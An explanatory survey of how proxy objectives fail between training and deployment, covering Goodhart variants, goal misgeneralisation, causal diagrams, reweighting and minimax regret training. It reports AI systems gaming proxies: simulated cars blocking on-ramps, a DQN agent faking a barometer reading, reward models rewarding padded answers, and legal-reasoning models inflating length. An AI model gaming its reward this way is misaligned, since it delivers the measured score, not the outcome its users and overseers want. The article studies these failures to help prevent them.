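# How Proxy Objectives Fail Between Training and Deployment: Simulation to Reality, Self-Play to Human Play

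## What a proxy objective is and what changes between training and deployment

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that the builders of an AI system optimise or score in place of the true objective, which is what they want the system to achieve in deployment. For example, traffic planners want shorter journeys, but average vehicle speed is easier to log. Proxies are common in machine learning because the true objective is often slow, expensive or dangerous to measure. In a simulator, by contrast, a robot can fall a million times without damage. Problems arise because builders choose and check a proxy under one set of conditions and then deploy the system under another.

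Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied the traffic case in a simulator where a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among many human drivers. Under ordinary driving, higher average speed correlated with shorter total commuting time. Cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the motorway on-ramps, which raised the average by keeping the main road clear but left drivers stuck on the ramps. On the true objective, where a score closer to zero is better, these cars scored about −57,400, compared with −2,280 for cars that imitated human driving.

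The simulated roads stayed the same, but optimisation led the cars into situations that rarely arise in normal traffic, where speed was no longer a good guide to journey time. Goodhart's law is the usual name for this effect, in which a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. A change of surroundings can also make speed a poor guide to journey time, even without further optimisation.

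### The working vocabulary

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score and adjusts itself to score higher. The examples use an imaginary delivery robot.

A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent chooses its actions. The robot's policy turns camera images into wheel speeds. A *reward* is the number the agent receives after a step, such as one point whenever a parcel reaches a doorstep. The *return* is the total reward in an episode, usually averaged over many episodes. If an episode is one day, a robot that delivers 80 parcels on an average day has a return of 80. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines *regret* as the shortfall from the best achievable return in the same situation. If the best possible robot would have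 averaged 90 parcels on the same route, the regret is 10. Unlike return, regret accounts for difficulty, since 80 parcels may be an excellent result on an icy day but a poor one on a dry day.

A *simulation* is a computational approximation of the real world, such as a software street where the robot practises. *Domain randomisation* means training across many randomly varied versions of a simulator, so that each practice run might have different lighting and a different pavement. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) explains that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world may look to the model like one more variation. The paper's object detector was trained only on simulated images with unrealistic random textures, but located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. Later researchers randomised the physics as well.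 *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) cites a robot that learned to push objects under varying mass, friction, damping and delay, and then did so on real hardware with no further training.

*Self-play* means training an agent with or against copies or past versions of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists Go, chess and poker among the games where self-play has produced strategies beyond human expertise. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of deployment, as when a robot that practised on dry pavements has to work through a wet winter.

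### Three things that go by the name of proxy

People use the word "proxy" for three different objects, and confusing them leads to the wrong repair.

One kind of proxy objective is the reward used in training, such as average speed in the traffic simulator. Developers write this reward down or fit it to human ratings, and they can inspect it afterward.

Another proxy objective is the goal that the policy has in effect learned, which nobody wrote down. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that gives ten points for reaching a coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ran past it to the end. The reward was correct, yet the agents behaved as if the aim were to reach the end of the level. "Goal"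 here describes behaviour and does not imply that the network contains a representation of a goal.

The last is the score used in evaluation, such as a success rate in a simulator or a win rate against copies. It may play no part in training. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats a benchmark as a measuring instrument, so users need a sound justification for whatever they conclude from its readings. The score can be misleading even when the policy is good, much as a policy can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward.

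### Splitting the shortfall in two

Suppose a policy scores well on its proxy in training and disappoints in deployment. Write P for its return on the proxy objective and T for its return on the true objective, both on one scale. Then:

P(training) − T(deployment) = [P(training) − P(deployment)] + [P(deployment) − T(deployment)]

The equation holds because the right-hand side subtracts P(deployment) and adds it back. It is useful because the two brackets have different causes. The first comes from the policy performing worse, even as measured by the proxy, and the second comes from the proxy no longer measuring the aim.

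The numbers in this delivery robot example are invented. The proxy counts how many of 100 parcels the robot's sensor registers as set down at the right door. The true objective counts how many of the 100 arrive there intact.

- Proxy return in training: 95
- Proxy return in deployment: 80
- True return in deployment: 60

The total shortfall is 95 − 60 = 35. The first bracket is 95 − 80 = 15, perhaps because the wheels slip on wet pavements. The second is 80 − 60 = 20, because the robot drops parcels from a height and some of the contents break. Nothing could break in the simulator, so the two counts agreed there. Better simulated friction might recover some of the 15 but none of the 20. Suppose instead that the proxy return in deployment had been 95 and the total shortfall still 35. The whole shortfall would then be in the second bracket, and a company that logged only the sensor count would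 see no problem.

Researchers who move robots from simulators to hardware mostly study the first bracket. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) defines the sim-to-real gap as a policy's score in simulation minus its score in reality, using the same metric for both. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) separates the reality gap, which is how far the two environments differ, from the performance gap, which is how far one policy's return differs between them. Nobody can build an exact copy of the world, but an exact copy is unnecessary because a robust policy can lose little performance even when the reality gap is wide.

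The second bracket also has a per-step form. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines a reward gap as the proxy reward minus the true reward for a given action in a given state. Averaging this gap over the states the policy reaches in deployment and the actions it takes there gives the second bracket per step. The bracket therefore depends on the policy as well as the proxy. For example, average speed is a very poor proxy when on-ramps are blocked, but that error adds nothing to the bracket until a policy blocks one. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel in the average, so the proxy can be wrong in individual cases even when the bracket is near zero.

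The two returns need a common scale before one can be subtracted from the other, since kilometres per hour minus minutes of commuting means nothing. One option is to set 0 at the return of some baseline policy and 100 at the best achievable return. A small gap does not by itself show that a policy is good. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a policy acting at random is likely to show a gap of zero between training and test, because it does equally badly in both. The second bracket also includes any disagreement between proxy and aim that already existed in training, as it did on the on-ramps. If the true return can be measured in training, it is worth measuring there too, since otherwise a reward that was wrong from the start may be mistaken for an effect of the shift.

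### Incapable, or capable of the wrong thing

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference with two tests of one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know in advance. During training, an expert bot visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. In one test, the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map. In the other, they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent followed this bot skilfully around the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, although its observations included them.

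The flipped view left the agent incapable. With the anti-expert, the agent remained capable but pursued the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. This second failure lost more reward than the first, since doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1.

It was also invisible beforehand, because as long as the bot was an expert, "follow the bot" and "visit the spheres in the right order" produced the same path and the same reward. No score computed from those episodes could separate the two goals, however many episodes there were. Including a few *distinguishing situations*, in which pursuing the proxy goal gives a worse result on the true one, may not help much either. On a scale from 0 to 1, a policy that fails completely in one training episode out of a hundred and is perfect in the rest still averages 0.99.

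The decomposition depends on which of the three proxies P stands for, so the user has to state it. If P is the training reward, the losses from the flipped view and from the anti-expert are both in the first bracket, because the reward was correct and the policy earned less of it. If P is "follow the bot", the first bracket is close to zero with the anti-expert, and the whole loss is in the second. A fall in reward alone doesn't show whether a policy is incapable or misdirected, so somebody has to look at what the policy is doing.

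The distinction affects which repairs help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with an internal model of how the world works. Improving that model should make the policy less incompetent, but if the policy's estimate of reward is skewed, it may only plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

### What can shift

In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) break each step of an agent's interaction with its environment into components and ask which ones changed. Four of these components, together with other agents, cover most of what deployment can change.

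- Starting situations: the car begins its journeys in a city it has never seen.
- Dynamics: the same braking has a different effect on gravel.
- Observations: at dusk the same street produces a different camera image.
- Reward: the passengers want a different destination, or care about comfort more than the designers assumed. Da and colleagues note that researchers tend to design rewards around whatever simulator is at hand, which leaves real cases uncovered.
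- Other agents: drivers elsewhere merge more aggressively. An agent raised on self-play is especially exposed here, because every partner or opponent it has met was some version of itself.

For a single agent, other agents are part of the dynamics, but they deserve their own entry because they can learn and respond. Wibowo and colleagues also count changes in how the policy runs, such as when engineers compress a network to fit cheaper hardware.

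How much performance drops depends heavily on which component changes. Wibowo and colleagues cite results from the Robust-Gymnasium benchmark in which a policy for a simulated running robot had a return of 5,751. Random noise in its observations cut the return to 901, while noise of the same nominal size in its actions cut it only to 3,790, though equal noise levels may not be equally severe shifts.

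Some shifts are also hard to notice. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time and sees its position correctly. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, and its camera image is mirrored. The log records "left" at 70% of starts in both periods, so a monitor that checks only those first readings would miss both changes.

### What a score licenses

Anyone who trains on a proxy, or receives a score from someone who did, must decide whether a score earned in one environment supports a claim about another. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, traces the problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green equally as well as the hypothesis that they are "grue", meaning green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Similarly,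 an agent that scores perfectly beside an expert bot may have learned to visit the spheres in order or to follow the bot.

Reynolds concludes that we can justify only a particular inference from a result to specific cases under specific conditions, never a benchmark as such. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that evaluators using data from deployed systems, such as automated cars, should state the claim that a measurement supports and the conditions and assumptions it rests on.

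Driving results collected by Wibowo and colleagues show how narrow the range of conditions covered by a test score can be. One method, SRM, reached a return of about 92 on simulated highways. Its return was 90 under mild changes in weather and light, 45 under severe ones, and 13 on road layouts with roundabouts, narrow roads and tunnels. A tester who had tried only the mild changes would have had an accurate score for those conditions, but no evidence that the car could handle a roundabout.

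## Working out which causal link a shift will break

A causal diagram shows which quantities affect which others. An arrow from rain to wheel slip, for example, means that changing the rain would change the slip. A diagram for a proxy starts with the policy's behaviour, ends with the proxy and the true objective, and includes whatever connects them.

In the delivery robot's diagram, how the robot sets a parcel down affects both whether the sensor registers it and how hard it lands, which in turn affects whether the contents survive. The sensor count and the count of intact parcels are at the ends of separate branches, so something can go wrong on one branch without affecting the other.

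*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) describes two operations on such diagrams. The first represents someone setting a variable directly, and it deletes every arrow leading into that variable and keeps the rest. The second represents differences between two settings, and it adds a marker pointing at each variable whose mechanism, the rule that produces its value from its causes, may differ between them. Leaving a variable unmarked assumes that its mechanism is the same in both settings. For the robot, breakage needs a marker because nothing could break in the simulator, but the sensor reading doesn't need one if the simulated sensor behaves like the real one.

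With the markers in place, the next step is to look for a marked variable between the behaviour and the objective, and for any route by which the policy could raise the proxy without improving the objective. Drawing the diagram requires knowing how the system works, because data alone is not enough to determine it. Pearl and Bareinboim give two diagrams that fit the same data equally well but lead to different predictions about a new city.

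### Quality plus noise

Suppose each candidate policy has a quality S, which is normally distributed across candidates with mean 0 and variance 1. The true objective is S, and the proxy is S plus independent, normally distributed noise. The causal diagram has one arrow from quality to the proxy and another from noise to the proxy.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) derive a correlation of 1/√(1 + noise variance) between proxy and objective. The slope of objective on proxy, which is the average rise in quality for each extra point of proxy, is 1/(1 + noise variance). This slope follows from an equation for this kind of proxy in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, its variance is 0.25, so the correlation is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89, and the slope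 is 1/1.25, or 0.8.

| Standard deviation of noise | Correlation | Slope | Expected quality at a proxy score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The slope applies when someone selects among candidates without changing them. High scorers are partly lucky, but with a noise level of 0.5 they are mostly good. If an agent instead raises the proxy directly, for example by waving an empty gripper past the sensor, its action doesn't affect S, so the objective doesn't change however many points the agent gains. The correlation in the training log would still be 0.89, because the log came from candidates that never tried this.

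### Goodhart's law and its variants

Goodhart's law goes back to 1975, when the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, said that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when people try to use it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant use the name for cases where optimisation itself causes the breakdown, and distinguish four variants.

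- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise.
- Extremal: selection reaches a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: an intervention by the person or system doing the optimising changes the relation.
- Adversarial: another agent, with different goals, changes the relation.

The linear example shows the regressional variant, in which no arrow breaks. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with drafting a basketball team on height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, while *Embedded Agency* describes it as the easiest variant to beat, by using Bayes' rule. Both are right, because the shortfall will occur, but anyone who knows the noise level can predict it and read a score of 3 as 2.4. This discount can also change which candidate to pick. A candidate that scores 3 on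 a test with a noise level of 2 has an expected quality of 0.6, while one that scores 1 on a test with a noise level of 0.5 has a higher expected quality of 0.8.

All four variants begin with optimisation, so they leave out relations that change only because the environment does. Anyone preparing for deployment has to consider those relations too, and a diagram can show both kinds of change.

### Four ways for the link to fail

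**A shared cause that the agent bypasses.** The proxy predicts the objective well because a hidden cause affects both, though neither affects the other. If the agent's action can also affect the proxy alone, the agent can change the proxy without changing the objective.

*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) gives a small example of a dog in Scotland. Air pressure, which the dog cannot see, affects both a barometer reading and the coming weather. The dog earns 8 points for going out in sunshine without its coat and 4 for going out in rain with it, and loses 8 for the wrong outfit. It can also wait or press a button that sets the barometer to high, losing one point either way.

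Ashton trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and DQN, ten times each. In all ten A2C runs, the dog learned to wait for a genuinely high reading, and earned an average reward of 4.15. In all ten DQN runs, it learned to press the button whenever the reading was low and then leave without a coat, which earned an average of 2.05. The reward was correct throughout, so the high reading was a proxy goal that the policy learned in training, not one that the reward specified. Ashton suggests that DQN failed partly because it learns from a store of past steps with no record of earlier button presses, which mixes genuine high readings with those caused by the button.

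The same diagram can describe a language model that pads its answers. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates this case with a hidden variable, user engagement, that affects both the quality and the length of an answer, while human preference depends on quality alone. The reward model receives the exact length but only a noisy measurement of quality. Length therefore carries some extra information about quality, so the reward model gives it weight, and padding raises the reward. Statistically removing the influence of length from the other variables brought that weight to about zero, but someone has to suspect length before they can make this correction.

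**A changed step from behaviour to outcome.** Here the marker points at the outcome of the policy's behaviour, and the link can break without any optimisation. The robot releases a parcel from the same height as in simulation, but on a real doorstep the contents break.

The marker's position determines whether the proxy registers the change. Wheel slip occurs before the branches divide, so it lowers both the sensor count and the number of intact parcels. Breakage occurs only on the objective's branch, so the sensor count stays high. To detect such changes through the proxy, a designer should therefore measure as far along the objective's branch as is practical. Training in a simulator can make this mechanism worse, because a policy may learn behaviour that scores well only because of the simulator's errors.

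Even if every arrow in the causal diagram is correct, the shape of the relation behind one of them may have been checked only over a limited range. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers where longer was always better. The model learns that more length is always good, but beyond some length outside the training data, longer answers stop being better.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this failure can happen. The fitted relation may be too simple, like a straight line drawn through a short piece of a curve. Or the world may follow a different rule beyond some threshold, so that even a relation that fits the observed range perfectly fails past that point. Their example is wind speed, whose relation to height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

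*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of models trained for legal reasoning, describes a recent case involving length. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Answers grew until they reached the model's output limit. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03, so the proxy had stopped being useful well before deployment.

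If another agent responds to the policy, the causal diagram needs an arrow from the policy to that agent's behaviour, and arrows from there to both the proxy and the objective. In training, this agent may have been absent, fixed or of a different kind. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story in which British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. The other agent need not be hostile or even aware of the proxy. For example, two copies of a policy can settle on a convention that a human partner does not share.

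El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system that adjusts by a certain step size each time the user asks for more or less of something. The user's requests drift towards whatever they have already seen. The test used to choose the step size modelled the user's underlying taste correctly but underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 randomly drawn step sizes, test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. Yet the step size with the highest test score, 61,099, scored only 986 on true satisfaction, when 56,539 was achievable. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not offer this toy model as compelling evidence about real recommenders, but it shows that the choice with the best test score can do badly on the true objective even when the two correlate well overall.

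### Harder optimisation in a fixed environment

Some of these failures can occur without any change in the environment. Gao and colleagues measured one by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised language models against the smaller models, and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score.

The gold score rose and then fell. One method, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy rates highest. For this method the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it at values up to 60,000. The models date from 2022 and are small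 by current standards, but the result helps separate two causes. If the proxy were quality plus normal noise, the gold score would keep rising, with a slope below one. They therefore attribute most of the fall to the extremal variant.

The distinction affects which repairs work. Developers can pause several times during optimisation to train a new reward model on fresh judgements of the current outputs. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that this reduces the loss from optimising too far but does not change the regressional shortfall.

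Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rise and fall geometrically. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The points for all possible policies fill a region with flat sides, and each reward function determines the direction in which return rises fastest.

Suppose a person is walking across a room, where the true objective is how far east they get and the proxy is how far north-east they get. Walking north-east improves both until they meet a wall that runs north-north-west. If they follow the wall in that direction, they still gain some distance to the north-east, so the proxy keeps rising, but they also move slightly west, so the true objective falls. The walker's aim, the proxy and the objective are all unchanged, but the wall blocks every direction that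 would improve both measures.

Karwowski and colleagues found such a fall in 19.3% of 30,400 data points from small artificial environments. This figure depends on how they generated the environments and rewards, so it is not an estimate for real systems, but it shows that the effect is neither rare nor inevitable.

They also prove that stopping early can prevent the fall if the designer knows an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true objective. Under their rule, training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of movement, as a fraction of the steepest possible gain, drops below the sine of that angle. In the room, the angle is 45 degrees and its sine is 0.71. Along the wall, the walker gains only 0.38 metres to the north-east for each metre walked, so under the rule the walker stops on reaching the wall.

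However, the walker might have stopped unnecessarily. If the true objective had been north instead of east, it would also have been 45 degrees from the proxy, and following the wall would have worked well. The rule must allow for every objective within the angle. In the experiments it prevented every fall but reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the designer's limit on the angle is too small.

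### What the tail of the error implies

How hard one can safely optimise a proxy also depends on how often it makes very large errors. These are extremely rare if the errors follow a normal distribution, which has a light tail, but much more common if they follow a power law, which has a heavy tail.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang analysed a proxy equal to the goal plus an independent error. If both the goal and the error are normally distributed, as in the linear example, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers shrinks towards zero, but very slowly. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, the expected goal value rises at first as selection becomes stricter, then falls back to what a random choice would give. This is because scores above a certain level are impossible without error, so a high score mainly indicates a huge error. If both have heavy tails,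 the outcome depends on which tail is heavier, and the proxy can be very reliable among the top scorers when the goal has the heavier one.

For heavy-tailed errors, their analysis suggests that selection may be harmful when it keeps a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation. A correlation of 0.9 then supports selecting roughly the top half, and 0.99 the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% takes a correlation of 0.99995, and training a policy by keeping the best of thousands of variations takes an even higher one.

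Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. In the normally distributed case, the goal still increases without limit as selection becomes stricter, if it varies more than the error. They call this benign because optimising still works, even though the correlation between proxy and goal disappears among top scorers. They also constructed a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to accompany low quality. There, stricter selection drives the goal to its minimum, and a lighter tail makes it fall faster. A designer therefore needs to know both how large the errors can get and whether the proxy overrates bad candidates in particular.

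A common safeguard is to penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy gives a reason for this. It requires a correlation with the true reward only in the situations that some base policy visits, so the correlation is unchecked elsewhere. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that the standard penalty on a language model's outputs works when the reward error has a light tail. With a heavy tail, some policies can get arbitrarily high reward under the same penalty while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

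### Optimisation and a changed environment together

Optimisation and a changed environment can multiply each other's effects. Suppose the noise in the linear example has a standard deviation of 0.5 in training and 2 in deployment, perhaps because the real sensor is less precise. The table compares an average candidate with one whose proxy score is three standard deviations above average.

| Candidate | Noise 0.5 | Noise 2 |
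|---|---|---|
| Average | proxy 0, quality 0 | proxy 0, quality 0 |
| Three standard deviations above average | proxy 3.35, quality 2.68 | proxy 6.71, quality 1.34 |

The extra noise does not make the average candidate worse. Selection alone does not mislead a careful tester either, because multiplying 3.35 by the slope of 0.8 gives the correct figure of 2.68. After the change, the same calculation would multiply 6.71 by 0.8 and give 5.37, four times the true figure. Testing an unoptimised policy in the new environment would not have revealed the problem.

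The slope can also change when every arrow stays the same. In *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021) consider a hidden factor such as smoking that affects both current and long-term health, while current health also affects long-term health directly. The best slope for predicting long-term health from current health depends on how much smoking varies in the population. Suppose that in every population all three effects have a strength of 1, and current health also has independent variation with a variance of 1. Then the slope is 1 where everyone smokes the same amount, 1.5 where smoking has a variance of 1, and close to 2 where its variance is very large.

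Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule has a related limit, because the range of behavior a policy can produce and the angle between the proxy and true rewards both depend on how the environment responds to actions. A stopping point that is safe in a simulator may not be safe on a street, where the same actions have different effects.

### When a result can be carried to a new population

Sometimes a designer can correct for a shift by calculation, without new trials. Pearl and Bareinboim work out when this is legitimate. Their example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works the same way within each age group in both cities, then:

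effect in New York = sum over age groups of (effect in that group in Los Angeles × share of that group in New York)

Suppose the treatment cures 60% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. In Los Angeles, where 70% of patients are younger, it cures 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 = 51% overall. In New York, where 40% are younger, the predicted cure rate is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 30 = 42%. This reweighting works because the marker in the diagram points at age and not at the outcome. If another marker pointed at the outcome because New York's hospitals gave the treatment differently, the 60% and 30% would no longer apply, and reweighting by age would not correct the prediction.

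Reweighting by the wrong subgroups can introduce an error. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age, which the trial might not have recorded, with language proficiency, which correlates with age but has no effect on the treatment or its outcome. Suppose New Yorkers and Angelenos have different language skills. The same skill scores could arise in two ways. If New Yorkers acquire those skills at a younger age and the two cities have the same mix of ages, the Los Angeles average applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting by skill would make it wrong. If the skills differ because the ages differ, the average needs adjusting.

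An engineer who reweights simulator results by weather faces the same problem. If the robot delivers 90 parcels on dry days and 60 on wet ones, the engineer can forecast its deliveries in a rainier city by weighting those figures by the city's share of dry and wet days. The forecast will be right only if wet weather affects the robot through the same mechanism in the simulator and the city. A wet day may mean a film of water on smooth paving in the simulator but leaves on cobbles in the city. Reweighting also can't supply a result for a subgroup that never came up in testing, such as roundabouts for a car tested only on highways.

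Subgroups need different weights when the policy itself affects which cases fall into them. Pearl and Bareinboim's example is a drug that affects heart disease partly through cholesterol. Because taking the drug changes cholesterol, each level should be weighted by how common it is among people who take the drug in the new population, not by how common it is in the general population. On the simulated motorway, blocked on-ramps were rare under human driving and common under the cars trained to maximise average speed. Weighting by how often human drivers block a ramp would make those cars look far safer than they were.

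## Checking whether training can tell the proxy goal from the true goal

To find out what goal a policy might learn, a designer has to work out which other goals would have earned the same reward in the training situations.

A simulated mouse searches mazes for cheese and earns one point for reaching it. In almost every training maze, the cheese is in the top-left corner. In those mazes, a mouse that heads for the cheese takes the same path and earns the same point as one that heads for the corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in deployment, the corner-seeking mouse still finds its way around the walls, but it goes to the corner instead of the cheese. This is goal misgeneralisation, as when the agent followed the anti-expert bot.

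Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. Besides the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, they trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in one corner, and it kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. In another game, Keys and Chests, the agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When tested on levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

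They argue that the failure has two preconditions. Training must be varied enough to teach real skill, since an agent that has only memorised a sequence of moves will fail for lack of skill. There must also be a proxy goal that correlates with the reward in training but not later. Most practical problems meet both conditions, so the outcome depends mainly on which goal the algorithm learns more easily. A proxy has an advantage if it relies on simpler features or if the agent reaches it more often than the true goal, as with the keys.

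### Two theorems about rare situations

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a situation non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. They call it distinguishing by a margin C if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible true return. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, while one with the cheese elsewhere is usually distinguishing. The exception is a maze where walls cut the cheese off completely. Every policy then scores zero on the true goal, so the maze gives no evidence about the mouse's goal.

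Let α be the share of distinguishing situations in training and β their share in deployment. The worrying case is α close to 0 and β close to 1. Let V(π) be the average true return of a policy π, on a scale from 0 to 1, and V* the best achievable average.

Ordinary training aims for the highest average return, but in practice it stops a little short of the best. Call the shortfall it tolerates ε. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and for which:

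V*(training) − V(π, training) ≤ ε

V*(deployment) − V(π, deployment) > βC

Suppose that 1% of training mazes and all deployment mazes are distinguishing, and that a corner-seeking mouse loses at least 0.9 in each distinguishing maze. In training, it loses nothing in 99% of mazes and at most 1 in the rest, so its average loss is at most 0.01. In deployment, its average loss is at least 0.9. A developer who stops training once the return is within 0.01 of the best cannot tell from the return whether the mouse is corner-seeking.

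The theorem shows that the failure is possible, not that it will happen. Many policies may come within 0.01 of the best, and the theorem does not predict which one a given algorithm will find.

Minimax regret training judges a policy by its worst case instead of its average. Imagine an adversary that looks at each policy and picks the mix of situations in which that policy has the most regret. The best policy is then the one whose highest regret is lowest. Write G(π, D) for the average regret of π over a mix of situations D, and suppose that training comes within ε of the ideal:

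max over D of G(π, D) ≤ [min over π′ of max over D of G(π′, D)] + ε

Then, whatever α and β are:

V*(deployment) − V(π, deployment) ≤ ε

Regret in deployment cannot exceed the worst case, because the adversary could have picked the deployment mix. A policy that can see which maze it is in could, in principle, act optimally in every maze, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A mouse whose worst-case regret is 0.01 has a regret of at most 0.01 in deployment. The corner-seeking mouse would not meet that bound, because the adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the mouse's regret is at least 0.9.

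The guarantee is weaker if the policy cannot see everything that matters. Suppose some mazes hide the cheese behind one of two closed doors, and the mouse has time to open only one. The adversary can then keep any policy's regret at 0.5 or above. Removing a regret of less than 0.5 in other mazes would not improve the worst case, so training may leave it in place. If deployment contains no such doors, the bound on the loss there rises from ε to ε + 0.5. If the adversary fails to find the highest regret, the bound also rises by the difference between the highest regret and the regret it found.

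### Testing the theorems in three maze worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three 13-by-13 grid worlds. They varied the share of distinguishing mazes in training from 0.00001 to 0.1 and measured the agents' return on distinguishing mazes. One training method was domain randomisation, which here means drawing new mazes at random from a fixed mix.

| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing mazes that domain randomisation needed |
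|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

With smaller shares, domain randomisation produced agents that did well in ordinary mazes and badly in distinguishing ones. But these agents scored high on the proxy goal, which the researchers had never used as a reward, so the agents were competent but pursuing the wrong goal.

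The regret-based methods stored about 4,000 mazes where the policy's regret seemed highest, and trained the policy on those. PLR could store only mazes drawn from the original mix. ACCEL also made small random edits to stored mazes, such as adding a wall, and kept the edited mazes that had high regret. In Cheese in the Corner, the policy learned the right goal under every regret-based method when 1% of mazes in the original mix were distinguishing, and under some methods with even fewer. The methods succeeded because distinguishing mazes became much more common in the store than in the original mix. Each run took about twice as long as domain randomisation because the methods have to try out mazes before choosing among them.

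The percentages in the table are not general thresholds. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. The Cheese on a Dish result also depends on how the agent sees the maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the network the dish's position six times and the cheese's once, to make the dish easier to learn. When they gave each position once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust with a small share of distinguishing mazes.

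Longer training helped slightly. When 0.1% of the mazes in Cheese on a Dish distinguished the proxy goal from the true goal, agents trained with domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. When such mazes were rarer, 1.5 billion steps of domain randomisation were not enough to match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

#### When regret estimates are poor

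Calculating regret requires knowing the best achievable return, which is often unknown. The practical version of the regret-based methods instead used the highest return the agent had achieved so far in each maze. Suppose the best policy would open three chests, but the agent has only ever opened one. Its true regret is 2, but its estimated regret is 0, so the agent appears to have already mastered the maze.

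This happened in Keys and Chests. Distinguishing mazes there have only three chests, so an agent is unlikely to achieve a high return by chance. The estimates misled ACCEL so badly that it did worse than domain randomisation. With exact regret, ACCEL was robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share the researchers tried. However, finding the exact best return in a Keys and Chests maze meant comparing 21,600 orders for collecting the objects, and most real tasks have no such calculation.

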